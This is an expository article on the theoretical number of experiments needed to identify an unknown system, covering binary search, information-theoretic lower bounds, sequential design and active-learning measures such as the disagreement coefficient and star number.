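# How many experiments are needed to identify an unknown system: the theoretical bounds

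## What is being counted when we count experiments?

The *query complexity* of an identification problem is the number of experiments needed to identify an unknown system to a stated accuracy with a stated confidence. Several fields have worked out such numbers, mostly in their own terms. Machine-learning theorists count labelled examples, and group-testing theorists count pooled blood tests. Coding theory, causal discovery and control engineering have counterparts, as do bandits and reinforcement learning, where an experiment is a trial of one action among several. Many of the results prove that no procedure can succeed with fewer than a certain number of experiments. These limits do not depend on who is experimenting, so they apply even to a machine far more intelligent than any person.

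In this theory, an experiment is anything that takes an input and returns a result, which in the simplest case is yes or no. Machine learning researchers call the input an example and the result its label. In *Two faces of active learning*, Dasgupta describes a case where the example is a description of a molecule and the label is whether the molecule binds to a particular target. Descriptions are easy to obtain, but each label requires laboratory work.

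Before the first experiment, the experimenter needs a set of candidate descriptions of the system, called the *hypothesis class*. Each experiment rules out the hypotheses that predicted a different result. The hypotheses still consistent with the data form the version space, which Dasgupta describes as the candidates still "in the running". Identification is complete when one hypothesis is left, or when all those left agree closely enough for the purpose. Counting experiments only makes sense if the hypotheses are restricted in some way, because otherwise results on the inputs already tried would reveal nothing about the rest.

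### A hidden threshold

Suppose a dial has 2^20 (1,048,576) settings, numbered from 0. An alarm is silent below some hidden setting t and sounds from t upward. The hypothesis class is the set of 1,048,576 possible values of t. The only possible experiment is to turn the dial to a setting x and listen. This compares t with x, because the alarm sounds exactly when t ≤ x.

An experimenter who learns each result before choosing the next setting should start in the middle. If the alarm sounds, t lies in the lower half; otherwise, it lies in the upper half. Either way, 524,288 hypotheses remain. Each further test halves what remains, so one hypothesis is left after 20 tests in total. This strategy is called binary search. Nowak points out in *Generalized Binary Search* that when the number of positions is a power of two, each answer gives one binary digit of the hidden position.

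If the experimenter must choose every setting before seeing any results, the plan must contain 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 tests. The neighbouring hypotheses t = 500 and t = 501, for example, predict the same result at every setting except 500, where the alarm sounds if t is 500 and stays silent if t is 501. A plan that omits setting 500 therefore cannot tell them apart. Each of the 1,048,575 neighbouring pairs likewise needs a test at its own setting.

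Gerbner (2016), in *Rounds in a combinatorial search problem*, gives the standard names for the two approaches. In an *adaptive* search each question may depend on earlier answers, while in a *non-adaptive* search the questioner asks every question at the start. Brânzei, Paparas and Recker (2020), in *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds*, explain that a non-adaptive search often needs more questions because the questioner has to prepare for every possible pattern of answers. On the dial, binary search makes its first test at one setting, its second at one of two, its third at one of four, and so on up to its twentieth at one of 524,288. A plan that covers all these possibilities contains 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 524,288 tests, which is again 1,048,575.

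If the experimenter may instead ask any yes/no question about t, 20 questions are enough to identify it. The experimenter writes t as a string of 20 binary digits and asks of each digit whether it is 1. No question depends on the answer to another, so all 20 can be fixed in advance, and the answers give the digits of t. For a dial with eight settings, numbered 0 to 7, the three questions are whether t is among 4, 5, 6 and 7, whether it is among 2, 3, 6 and 7, and whether it is among 1, 3, 5 and 7. The answers yes, no, yes give the binary number 101, which is 5.

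The dial can test the first binary digit of t with one comparison, because that digit is 1 for every value from 4 to 7. No single setting can test the second digit, which is 1 in two separate blocks, 2–3 and 6–7. An adaptive experimenter can still find the second digit using only comparisons. Once she knows that t is in the upper half, for example, she only needs to separate 6–7 from 4–5, and one comparison does that.

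If the only permitted question is "is t exactly x?", each "no" rules out only one hypothesis. With 1,048,576 possible values of t, even an adaptive experimenter may need 1,048,575 guesses.

| Permitted question | Tests needed, chosen in sequence | Tests needed, fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison: is t at or below x? | 20 | 1,048,575 |
| Any yes/no question | 20 | 20 |
| Exact guess: is t equal to x? | 1,048,575 | 1,048,575 |

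So adaptivity reduces the number of experiments by a factor of more than 50,000 with comparisons, but does not reduce it with arbitrary questions or exact guesses, even though the unknown is the same in all three cases. Its value depends on how the permitted experiments divide up the hypotheses. Nowak makes the same point with a collection of disjoint intervals, one of which is the true one. Testing single points may take as many steps as there are intervals, whereas testing whole stretches of the line reduces this to the logarithm of the number of intervals.

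The apparatus usually determines which questions are available. A laboratory that can mix blood samples, and knows that exactly one of them is infected, can ask the j-th digit question by pooling all the samples whose number has a 1 in the j-th place, but a listener at a dial has no way to ask it. *Twenty (simple) questions* (2016) proves that an adaptive strategy using only comparisons and exact guesses can come within one question, on average, of the best strategy that uses arbitrary questions, however unequal the odds of the different positions.

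### Upper and lower bounds

An *upper bound* on query complexity comes from a method and a proof that it succeeds. Binary search gives an upper bound of 20 for the dial. A *lower bound* is a proof that every method needs at least a certain number of experiments, including methods nobody has thought of yet. The argument about settings 500 and 501 is a typical example. Two hypotheses produce identical data under the experimenter's plan, so any conclusion she draws, however well she analyzes the data, is wrong for one of them.

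The matching lower bound comes from counting, since 20 yes/no answers can distinguish at most 2^20 possibilities. *Twenty Questions Games Always End With Yes* (2010) gives this as the reason for the number in the parlour game's name. When the upper and lower bounds are equal, as they are here, the number of questions needed is known exactly. Often the bounds agree only up to a constant factor, and sometimes they are far apart.

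Such numbers usually describe the worst case. Gerbner defines the complexity of a search problem as the number of questions that an optimal strategy needs for the least favourable answer. Someone guessing exact positions might find t on the first try, and on average would go through about half the list. A lower bound also depends on the hypothesis class and the permitted experiments. An experimenter who already knows that t is among the first 1,024 settings needs 10 comparisons instead of 20, which is consistent with the bound because she is solving a smaller problem.

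### Being nearly right, most of the time

A threshold t in nature can usually be any real number, so no finite series of yes/no results can identify it exactly. The usual, looser target is defined by two numbers. The *accuracy* ε (epsilon) is the largest error allowed in the answer. For a yes/no system, the error is the probability that the chosen hypothesis mispredicts the result on a new input. The *failure probability* δ (delta) is the largest allowed chance of exceeding that error, for instance because the sample was unlucky.

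*On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) defines the sample complexity as the smallest number n of labelled examples for which the best strategy has an error of ε or more with probability at most δ, even for the worst true hypothesis and input distribution. The literature also calls this number the *label complexity* when labels are the resource being counted.

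How the learner gets its examples matters a great deal. In *passive learning*, the examples arrive at random, each with its label. In *pool-based active learning*, the learner has many random unlabelled examples and chooses which to have labelled. *Membership queries* give it more freedom, because it can experiment on any input it constructs, whether or not that input occurs naturally. In *Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries*, Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis (1990) allowed the learner to ask any yes/no question, in order to bound the improvement that any more limited choice could bring.

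A passive learner, which receives random examples, can estimate a threshold on a line by taking the lowest example on which the alarm sounded. This estimate is never too low, and its error exceeds ε only if no example fell in the stretch just above the true threshold that contains a share ε of the inputs. One random example misses that stretch with probability 1 − ε, so N independent examples all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^N. Keeping this probability to at most δ requires about (1/ε) ln(1/δ) examples. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the learner needs 299.

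A cleverer rule would not help much. Ten random examples miss a given 1% stretch about 90% of the time, and when they do, we can't tell from the data where in that stretch the threshold lies.

An active learner can take the same 299 examples without their labels and sort them along the line. The labels must switch once from silent to sounding, at one of 300 possible places. Binary search finds the switch using 9 labels, with the same guarantee as before. If the permitted error is halved to 0.005, the passive learner needs 598 labels and the active one needs 10. In general, the passive learner needs about 1/ε labels and the active one about log(1/ε). In Dasgupta's more extreme example, the passive learner needs a million labels and the active one about 20. The active learner still needs examples near the threshold, so it collects as many examples as the passive learner and reduces only the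 number of labels.

The threshold is the simplest interesting class, and richer classes need more data. The usual measure of richness is the *VC dimension* d, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 because they can give a single point either label but can't label the lower of two points as sounding and the higher as silent.

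### What the experimenter may assume

Everything so far belongs to the *realizable* setting: some hypothesis in the class describes the system exactly, and results carry no errors.

In the *noisy* setting, the true system is still in the class, but results are sometimes wrong. Suppose the alarm gives the wrong answer one time in ten, at random. A single test can no longer rule out any candidate for certain, so the experimenter has to accumulate evidence. *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (2023) proves that when noisy comparisons are all chosen in advance, their number must still grow in proportion to the length of the list.

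The *agnostic* setting drops the assumption that some hypothesis is exactly right. Suppose a defect silences the alarm over a range well above the threshold, and 3% of inputs fall in that range. No threshold describes this system exactly, and the best one errs on 3% of inputs. This error rate is called the *best-in-class error*, written ν (nu). The aim is now to do nearly as well as the best hypothesis, with error at most ν + ε, so if ε is 0.01, the total error can be at most 4%. An experimenter who wrongly assumes the system is a threshold is working under *misspecification*, and the guarantees of the realizable setting no longer apply.

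### How the counts grow

Theorists mostly care about how a count grows with the size of the problem, and they use notation that drops constant factors. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) gives the usual definitions. A count is O(g) if some constant multiple of g bounds it from above, and Ω(g) if some constant multiple of g bounds it from below. It is Θ(g) if both hold. A tilde over the letter means that logarithmic factors are dropped too.

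Three kinds of growth recur: logarithmic, polynomial and exponential. For a problem of size n = 1,000, the logarithm to base 2 is about 10, the square of n is a million, and the exponential 2^n has 302 digits. If n doubles, the logarithm goes up by 1, the square quadruples, and the exponential is multiplied by itself. An *exponential saving* replaces a count by roughly its logarithm, as when 1,048,575 comparisons become 20 or 1/ε labels become log(1/ε). A constant-factor saving, say from 1,000 experiments to 300, may matter a great deal in practice, but the ratio stays the same however large the problem gets.

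Big-O notation omits constant factors, which matter in a laboratory. A method that needs 500 log n experiments and one that needs 2 log n are both O(log n), although the first needs 250 times as many.

### Count, cost and time

A bound on the number of experiments does not limit the money or time they take. If each test of the dial takes a day, binary search takes 20 days on one apparatus. The plan fixed in advance takes one day but requires 1,048,575 copies of the apparatus. Someone with little time and plenty of equipment might prefer it, even though it uses more experiments. Some authors therefore also count *rounds*, which are batches of experiments run at the same time, before any of their results are seen. Binary search uses 20 rounds of one test each.

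Zhu reports that labelling ImageNet, a collection of roughly 15 million photographs on which researchers trained image-recognition systems, took 48,940 annotators in 167 countries more than two years. The number of labels alone determines neither the duration, which also depends on how many people work at once, nor the cost, since a single label in medicine or robotics may require an expert's time or a physical trial.

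Computing time is separate from the number of experiments. Choosing the next test on the dial is trivial, but with a complicated hypothesis class it can be hard to work out which experiment would best divide the remaining candidates. Nowak leaves this work out of the count, on the ground that computation is often easier to obtain than correct answers. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) separately counts labels and the unlabelled examples that the learner inspects, and excludes running time from both counts. Bounds of this kind therefore place no limit on how much computation the experimenter uses.

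## What is the smallest number of experiments any experimenter could need?

The counting argument that gave the lower bound of 20 tests for the dial works for any system. A series of m yes/no experiments can come out in at most 2^m ways, so identifying one of N hypotheses with certainty takes at least log2 N of them, a minimum called the *counting bound*.

The counting bound also applies to adaptive experimenters, as *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2026) points out for pooled tests. An adaptive strategy is a rule that chooses each experiment from the results so far. Once the rule is fixed, each hypothesis still leads to exactly one series of results, and m two-outcome experiments have only 2^m possible series.

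Accepting some risk of failure hardly lowers the number of tests needed. *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* (Baldassini, Johnson and Aldridge, 2013) proves that if all N hypotheses are equally likely, m tests identify the right one with probability at most 2^m/N. The tests can produce at most 2^m different series of results, and the experimenter can do no better than pick one hypothesis for each series, so she is right for at most 2^m of the N hypotheses. On the dial, 19 tests succeed at most half the time, 15 tests at most one time in 32, and 10 tests at most one time in 1,024. Even if lucky results sometimes let her stop early, an experimenter who continues until she is certain needs at least log2 N − 2 tests on average, which is 18 on the dial.

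### When counting is too optimistic

Suppose a prize is in one of 1,024 closed boxes, and the only experiment is to open a box. As with exact guesses on the dial, the counting bound is far too low. It is 10, but the experimenter may have to open 1,023 boxes. Opening m boxes can produce only m + 1 different histories, because the prize turns up in one of the m boxes or in none of them. Even for a 95% chance of success, she must be prepared to open 972 boxes and then guess.

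Almost every result is the one the experimenter expected, so she learns little from it. *Entropy* measures how much she learns from a result on average, in bits. If the possible results have probabilities p1, p2 and so on, the entropy is the sum of p × log2(1/p) over all of them. A result that is equally likely to be yes or no has an entropy of 1 bit. If "yes" has a probability of 1%, the entropy is 0.08 bits. The first box holds the prize with probability 1/1,024, so opening it yields about 0.011 bits on average, and the experimenter needs 10 bits to locate the prize.

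Aldridge and colleagues describe the same problem in the US Army's screening of recruits for syphilis in the 1940s. Few recruits had the disease, so nearly all individual tests would come back negative. In 1943, Robert Dorfman proposed mixing blood from many recruits and testing the mixture. A mixture is more likely to test positive than one recruit's blood, so the test is more informative.

### Fano's inequality

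Entropy also measures the experimenter's uncertainty about the system, which is log2 N bits when there are N equally likely hypotheses. The *mutual information* between the results and the true hypothesis is the average amount by which the results reduce this uncertainty. It equals the entropy of the results when they are error-free and is smaller when they contain errors. If the alarm is wrong one time in ten, a test in the middle of the dial still comes out yes or no equally often, so its result has 1 bit of entropy. However, 0.47 bits of that come from the alarm's errors, and only 0.53 bits are information about the threshold.

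Let C be the largest number of bits that one result can carry about the unknown, on average. *Fano's inequality* then gives a lower bound on the number of experiments. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain the idea behind it. Suppose the experimenter names a hypothesis and is wrong with probability at most δ. To find the truth from her answer, one could first ask whether it is right, which settles at most 1 bit. Only if it is wrong, a fraction δ of the time, would one need up to log2 N further bits. So at most 1 + δ log2 N bits of uncertainty remain. She started with log2 N, and m experiments supplied at most mC, which means that

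m ≥ ((1 − δ) log2 N − 1) / C.

For the dial with δ = 0.05, the numerator is 0.95 × 20 − 1 = 18. Error-free tests have C = 1, so the bound is 18 experiments. The alarm that is wrong one time in ten has C ≈ 0.53, so the bound is 18/0.53, or about 34.

On the error-free dial, Fano's inequality gives a bound of 18 tests, which is weaker than the 20 that counting gives for the same δ. The difference is much larger when there are too few tests. With 10 tests, Fano's inequality only limits the chance of success to 55%, while counting limits it to one in 1,024. But Fano's inequality also applies to noisy results, results with more than two values, and answers that only need to be nearly right. If an answer within 10 settings of the true threshold is good enough, each answer covers up to 21 settings. Scarlett and Cevher show that N can then be replaced by N/21, which lowers the bound to 14 tests.

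The same method works when the unknown is a real number. The theorist picks a finite set of values, spaced so that any sufficiently accurate estimate would reveal which of them is true. Estimation is then at least as hard as identification within the set, and Fano's inequality applies. Scarlett and Cevher call the choice of set "somewhat of an art". A larger set makes identification harder and the bound stronger, but if the values are too close together, a good estimate no longer reveals which one is true.

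### Why adaptive choice does not evade the bound

An experimenter who sees each result before choosing the next experiment still gains at most mC bits from m experiments. *Information-Theoretic Bounds for Adaptive Sparse Recovery* (Aksoylar and Saligrama, 2014) works through the proof. The total information is the sum of what each step adds to the steps before it. At each step, her choice of experiment adds nothing, because she made it from results she already had, and the new result adds at most C bits, whichever experiment she chose.

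Adaptive choice can keep the information from each result close to C. A fixed plan that tests the dial at one quarter, one half and three quarters of its range reveals only which quarter the threshold is in. That is 2 bits from three tests, because the result of the middle test always makes one of the outer tests redundant. An adaptive experimenter skips the redundant test and uses the third test to halve the remaining quarter, which gives 3 bits. Aksoylar and Saligrama's bound accounts for this gain because it divides the missing information by the *average* information per experiment, which depends on the strategy.

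### What a prior is worth

The bounds so far treat all hypotheses as equally likely. If some are more likely than others, the entropy H of the unknown is below log2 N, so the experimenter has less to find out. The experimenter then needs at least H error-free yes/no experiments on average. The numerator in Fano's inequality becomes H − 1 − δ log2 N.

Suppose the threshold has a 90% chance of being among the first 1,024 settings of the dial and a 10% chance of being among the rest, with all settings within each group equally likely. The entropy is then 11.5 bits instead of 20. A good strategy first tests which group contains the threshold, then runs a binary search on that group. It needs 11 tests nine times out of ten and at most 21 otherwise, so at most 12 on average. An experimenter who can accept a 10% chance of failure can ignore the unlikely settings and use 10 tests. But the worst case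 does not improve, because the threshold can still be anywhere on the dial.

### Information depends on the instrument

C depends on both the instrument and what it measures. A yes/no test gives at most 1 bit, and a meter with 1,024 distinguishable readings gives at most 10, so two meter readings could in principle identify one of 2^20 hypotheses. A one-megapixel greyscale photograph with 8 bits per pixel contains 8 million bits, far more than the 20 bits of missing information about the dial.

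Few of the bits in a photograph may bear on the question. A photograph of the alarm's warning light carries at most 1 bit about the threshold, however sharp it is. A photograph of the mechanism behind the dial might show the threshold directly, in which case one photograph would be enough. The bound of 20 tests therefore holds only for experimenters limited to yes/no results.

Better analysis cannot raise C. By the *data processing inequality*, which Scarlett and Cevher use as the first step in nearly all such proofs, anything computed from the results can contain less information about the unknown than the results themselves, but not more.

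### How fast evidence builds up

If a coin lands heads either 50% or 51% of the time, there are two hypotheses, so the experimenter needs only 1 bit of information and the counting bound is one toss. The form of Fano's inequality given above doesn't give a useful bound here, because its numerator is negative when N = 2. A tighter bound comes from measuring how quickly tosses build up evidence for one hypothesis over the other.

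The evidence from one toss is the logarithm of the ratio of the result's probability if the coin is fair to its probability if the coin is biased. With natural logarithms, a head contributes ln(0.50/0.51) = −0.0198, and a tail contributes ln(0.50/0.49) = +0.0202. If the coin is fair, these almost cancel, leaving an average of 0.0002 per toss in favour of the fair coin. This average is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the two hypotheses.

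The lower bound follows in three steps:

1. The average total evidence is the average number of tosses times 0.0002, even if the experimenter decides when to stop by looking at the results. Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, stresses that this step is an exact equation.
2. Her verdict summarises the tosses, so it cannot separate the hypotheses better than the tosses do. If she is to be wrong at most 5% of the time, she must answer "fair" at least 95% of the time when the coin is fair and at most 5% of the time when it is biased. The KL divergence between a 95% chance and a 5% chance is 0.95 ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.95) = 2.65.
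3. The average total evidence must therefore be at least 2.65, which takes 2.65/0.0002, or about 13,000 tosses.

The size of the difference matters far more than the permitted error. Telling 50% from 60% takes about 130 tosses on average, because the KL divergence grows roughly as the square of the difference. Reducing the error probability a hundredfold, from 5% to 0.05%, raises the 13,000 tosses to about 38,000.

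Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, give a version for several kinds of experiment. Each experiment contributes the average number of times it is used, multiplied by its KL divergence between the truth and a rival hypothesis. If the correct answer would be different under the rival, these contributions must add up to at least ln(1/(2.4δ)), which approaches ln(1/δ) for small δ. This is called the *change-of-measure bound* because its proof compares the probability of the same event under two hypotheses.

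The bound must hold against every such rival at once, and only experiments whose results depend on which of the two systems is true count toward it. On the dial, only tests at setting 500 can separate a threshold of 500 from one of 501. If the alarm is wrong one time in ten and the experimenter may be wrong 5% of the time, she needs at least 1.5 tests at that setting on average when the threshold is 500. With an error-free alarm, one result can rule out a rival completely, which makes the KL divergence infinite and the bound trivial. A useful minimum then has to come from a counting argument.

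When both hypotheses are fully specified, a test can nearly reach the bound. In the 1940s, Abraham Wald devised a test that adds up the evidence and stops as soon as the total passes a threshold in either direction. Balsubramani applied it to an e-mail marketing experiment in which 1.25% of customers who received an e-mail made a purchase, compared with 0.57% of those who received none. The test needed 2% to 14% more observations than the bound, for both purchases and site visits, at permitted error rates from 10% down to 0.01%.

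Stopping early is a form of adaptivity. If the number of coin tosses must be fixed in advance, a 5% error takes about 27,000 tosses, roughly twice as many as with early stopping. Kaufmann and colleagues report that for normally distributed measurements with known possible means, the ratio approaches four, rather than growing exponentially, as the permitted error shrinks.

### Chernoff's sequential design

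Wald's experimenter repeats one experiment and decides only when to stop. The statistician Herman Chernoff added the choice of which experiment to run next, as *Active Hypothesis Testing for Quickest Anomaly Detection* (2014) explains. His *Sequential Design of Experiments* (1959, reprinted 1992) starts from a scientist whose first experiments are "preliminary and tentative" and who forms a more definite view of the underlying theory as data come in.

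Suppose a chemist's sample is compound A, and she has to rule out B and C. Each run of the first assay adds 0.4 units of evidence against B but only 0.1 against C, and the second assay does the reverse. If she uses only one assay, the evidence against one of the two compounds grows by only 0.1 units per run. An error probability of 0.1% requires 6.9 units against each, so she needs at least 69 runs on average. If she divides her runs equally between the assays, the evidence against each compound grows by 0.25 units per run, and the minimum falls to 28.

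In general, the best design is the mix of experiments that builds up evidence fastest against the rival hypothesis that is hardest to rule out. If D is the rate this mix achieves, the change-of-measure bound implies that any strategy with error probability at most δ needs at least about ln(1/δ)/D experiments on average when δ is small.

The chemist does not know at the start that the sample is A, so Chernoff's procedure treats the hypothesis that currently fits best as if it were true. At each step it picks an experiment at random, in the proportions that would be best for that hypothesis. It stops when the evidence for that hypothesis over its closest alternative passes a threshold. As δ goes to zero, the average number of experiments approaches the lower bound. Chernoff proved this for a finite number of hypotheses, and Albert's *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many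 States of Nature* (1961) extended the results to infinitely many.

The guarantee assumes that the experimenter knows how likely each result of each experiment is under every hypothesis, as *Chernoff Sampling for Active Testing and Extension to Active Regression* (2020) notes. Most of the theory also covers experiments that can be repeated independently, according to Chernoff's *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments* (1973). This excludes much of medical diagnosis, where repeating a test only corrects errors of measurement. The original proof also requires every experiment to distinguish every pair of hypotheses to some degree. Otherwise, an early wrong guess could lead to experiments that never reveal the mistake. *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing* (2012) removes this requirement by occasionally choosing an experiment uniformly at random.

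A more serious limitation is that the theory lets δ shrink while the number of hypotheses stays fixed. Experiments that are good at confirming the hypothesis that currently seems most likely may be poor at narrowing down a large number of hypotheses. In the rare-event search studied in *Information-Directed Random Walk for Rare Event Detection in Hierarchical Processes* (2016), the number of experiments Chernoff's procedure needs grows in proportion to the number of places to search. The same paper credits Naghshvar and Javidi with a procedure for which, under certain conditions, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of places.

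At ordinary error rates, even a small problem can require well over the minimum number of experiments. Balsubramani simulated an adaptive school test that uses 268 questions from a US science assessment to place pupils in achievement levels. For pupils close to a boundary between levels, Chernoff's procedure needed 1.29 to 1.68 times the theoretical minimum when the permitted error was 0.01%, and 2.59 to 3.98 times when it was 10%. Most of the excess came from a stopping rule so cautious that the actual error against the hardest rival was at most a fifth of the permitted level.

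## When does choosing each experiment after seeing the last result save exponentially many?

On the dial, adaptive choice saves exponentially many tests because some setting always splits the remaining thresholds in half. Most hypothesis classes don't always allow such an even split, so the learner needs a more general rule for choosing experiments. The theory of such rules is most complete for pool-based active learning in the realizable setting, when only labels are counted.

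### Asking only where hypotheses disagree

Cohn, Atlas and Ladner proposed the first general-purpose rule in 1994, and the field calls it CAL after their initials. It works as follows:

1. Start with every hypothesis in the class.
2. Take the next unlabelled example. If all remaining hypotheses predict the same label for it, write that label down without asking.
3. If at least two of them disagree, ask for the label and discard every hypothesis that predicted the other one.
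4. When the budget of labels runs out, return any remaining hypothesis.

The true hypothesis is never ruled out, so if all the remaining hypotheses assign an example the same label, that label must be correct. After m examples, the learner therefore has the same remaining hypotheses as a passive learner who was given all m labels.

On the dial, the thresholds that fit the results so far predict different results only between the highest setting known to be silent and the lowest known to sound. The k-th random example falls in this gap only if it is closer to the true threshold than every earlier example on its side, which has a probability of at most 2/k. If the true threshold is in the middle of the inputs, the expected number of labels needed for 299 examples is about 11, compared with 9 for binary search.

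Hanneke (2011), in *Activized Learning*, explains that researchers call this style of learning "mellow" because it never asks for a label it could infer but doesn't seek out the most informative examples. Greedier rules can need fewer labels, but CAL is easier to analyze because its label count depends on one quantity, the share of inputs on which the surviving hypotheses still disagree.

### The disagreement coefficient

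A learner can have nearly the right answer and still be in doubt about many inputs. Each surviving hypothesis might differ from the truth on only 1% of inputs, but if each differs on a different 1%, the survivors together disagree almost everywhere. The *disagreement coefficient* θ (theta), which Hanneke introduced in 2007, measures how bad this can get. Let B(r) be the set of hypotheses that differ from the truth on at most a fraction r of inputs, and let D(r) be the fraction of inputs on which at least two members of B(r) disagree. Then

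θ = the largest value of D(r)/r over all r greater than ε,

with a minimum of 1.

For thresholds, B(r) contains every threshold with at most a fraction r of the inputs between it and the true one. These thresholds disagree on a fraction r of the inputs on each side of the true threshold, so D(r) is 2r and θ is 2, however small ε is.

A *linear separator* gives one label to inputs on one side of a flat boundary and the other label to the rest. Suppose the boundary passes through the origin and the inputs are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere in k dimensions. *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv, 2014) reports that θ is then within a factor of 4 of the smaller of π√k and 1/ε. Tilting the boundary slightly in one direction changes few labels, but the tilts in all directions together cover a band around the boundary.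 In high dimensions, most of the sphere's surface lies within a distance of about 1/√k of any such boundary, so the band holds roughly √k times as many inputs as a single tilt affects. π√k is about 31 in 100 dimensions and about 314 in 10,000 dimensions.

A bounded θ leads to an exponential saving by a short argument. After m labelled examples, every hypothesis that still fits has an error of at most about d/m, where d is the VC dimension and the "about" hides a logarithmic factor. The survivors therefore all lie in B(d/m), and they disagree on at most a fraction θd/m of inputs. This is the probability that CAL needs the next label. Adding it up over the first m examples gives θd × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m), or roughly θd ln m. To reach error ε the learner must go through about d/ε examples, so the number of labels is about

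θ × d × log(1/ε),

again leaving out smaller logarithmic factors. For a threshold and 299 examples, θd ln m is 2 × 1 × ln 299 = 11.4, close to the average of 11 found by direct counting.

The saving depends on how large θ is, as well as on whether it is bounded. Separators through the origin have VC dimension k, so on the sphere CAL needs about k^1.5 × log(1/ε) labels, while passive learning needs about k/ε. CAL therefore needs fewer labels only when 1/ε is well above √k.

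Wiener and colleagues also prove a converse. When passive learning needs on the order of 1/ε labels, as it usually does, CAL can succeed with a power of log(1/ε) labels only if θ grows no faster than some power of log(1/ε).

### The hidden interval

Now suppose the alarm sounds only inside some interval of the dial. This change raises the VC dimension from 1 to 2 and makes little difference to a passive learner, but it can eliminate an active learner's exponential saving.

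Suppose an active learner knows that the interval is one of 50 separate stretches, each containing 2% of the inputs, and may err on at most 1% of inputs. Each negative result rules out only one stretch, so for a 95% chance of success she must be prepared to test 47 stretches and guess among the last three. A passive learner needs about 130 random labels for the same guarantee. If the stretches shrink to 0.2% of inputs and the permitted error ε to 0.1%, the numbers become 474 and about 1,500. The active learner needs about a third as many labels in both cases, and both counts grow in proportion to 1/ε.

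Choosing examples more cleverly would not help her, because she cannot tell the untested stretches apart before the first sounding result. CAL queries every label until it finds an example inside the interval.

The disagreement coefficient, θ, is large when the true interval is small. If the interval contains a fraction w of the inputs, θ is the larger of 1/w and 4. For r below w, the hypotheses in B(r) differ from the true interval only in where the two ends lie, and they disagree on at most a fraction 4r of the inputs. Once r exceeds w, B(r) also includes tiny intervals anywhere else on the dial, so its hypotheses disagree on every input. For an alarm that never sounds, θ is 1/ε, the largest value it can have.

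### The star number

Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, showed that the *star number* s determines whether a class contains this kind of trap. It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a hypothesis h and, for each input in the set, another hypothesis that labels that input differently from h but labels the rest of the set the same way.

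Thresholds have a star number of 2 because moving the threshold slightly can flip the output for the nearest input on either side, but flipping it for an input further away also flips it for those in between. Intervals have an infinite star number. If h outputs 0 on every chosen input, a tiny interval around any one of them flips the output for that input alone, however many inputs are chosen.

Adaptive choice saves many experiments on the dial but may save none in a star. On the dial, each pair of neighbouring thresholds needs its own test, but the pairs involve different thresholds, and a few results rule out nearly all of them. In a star, every rival is paired with the same hypothesis h. If h is true, each result rules out only one rival, so the experimenter must run every test.

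To turn this into a lower bound, spread the inputs evenly over the points of a star, with slightly more than a fraction ε on each. Missing a single flipped point then exceeds the permitted error, so the learner has to check nearly all of them. About 1/ε points fit, or s if that is smaller. For permitted errors below 1/9 and failure probabilities below 1/3, Hanneke and Yang prove that the label count in the worst case is, up to constant factors,

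- at least the largest of min(s, 1/ε), d and, for an infinite class, log(1/ε);
- at most log(1/ε) times the smallest of s, d/ε and sd/log s.

If the star number is finite, the number of labels therefore grows only as log(1/ε) as ε shrinks, whatever the distribution of inputs. If the star number is infinite, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels for some distributions and targets, as in passive learning. The worst case never grows at a rate in between, such as the square root of 1/ε, for any class.

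A finite star number can still be large. Hanneke and Yang calculate that if every interval must cover at least a fraction w of the dial's length, the star number is between about 2/w and 2/w + 2. With a minimum width of 1%, that is roughly 200, so the exponential saving begins only when 1/ε is well above 200. Without prior knowledge that rules out very short intervals, there would be no exponential saving.

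The same paper shows that the largest value of the disagreement coefficient, over all targets and distributions, is the smaller of s and 1/ε. Three other measures, defined for quite different algorithms, also reduce to the star number in the worst case.

### Halfspaces

*Halfspaces* are linear separators whose boundary need not pass through the origin. In two or more dimensions, their star number is infinite. Given any number of points on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so the points form a star around the hypothesis that gives them all the same label. In the worst case, therefore, active learning of halfspaces from a pool needs about as many labels as passive learning. This result does not cover an experimenter who can construct her own inputs.

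The worst case requires awkwardly arranged inputs and a boundary that cuts off very few of them. On the evenly covered sphere, a boundary through the origin always divides the inputs in half, so neither side is small enough to be hard to find. More generally, Wiener and colleagues cite a result that θ stays bounded if the inputs have a bounded density on a bounded region and the true boundary passes through a point of that region where the density is continuous. However, the bound depends on where the boundary lies and can be very large when the boundary only clips a corner of the region.

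### Holding the system fixed

In the worst case for intervals, the hidden interval gets shorter as the permitted error gets smaller. But a real system stays the same however small an error the experimenter permits. If the interval contains 1% of the inputs, she will find it after a few hundred random labels, and can then locate its two endpoints by binary search.

Hanneke analyses a learner that spends half its label budget on random inputs and, once it has found an input inside the interval, uses the other half to search for the interval's two ends. For an interval containing 1% of the inputs, his bound implies that about 2,000 labels are enough for an average error of one in 10,000, and about 2,900 for one in a million. A passive learner would need on the order of 10,000 labels for the first and a million for the second. The saving eventually becomes exponential for an interval containing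 a millionth of the inputs too, but the learner first needs about three million random labels to have a 95% chance of finding the interval.

If the alarm never sounds, this learner gets only silent examples and gives its default answer, "never". That answer is exactly right, and would have been right with no labels. But verifying that its error is below ε takes about 1/ε silent results, as it does for a passive learner. Balcan, Hanneke and Vaughan drew attention in 2010 to this difference between reaching an accurate answer and verifying it. For many of the savings that appear when the target is held fixed, the learner reaches an accurate answer with few labels but needs more to verify it. Hanneke therefore recommends counting labels without verification when comparing algorithms, but not when deciding how many to request in a particular application. An experimenter who must know when to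 stop needs the larger count, which includes verification.

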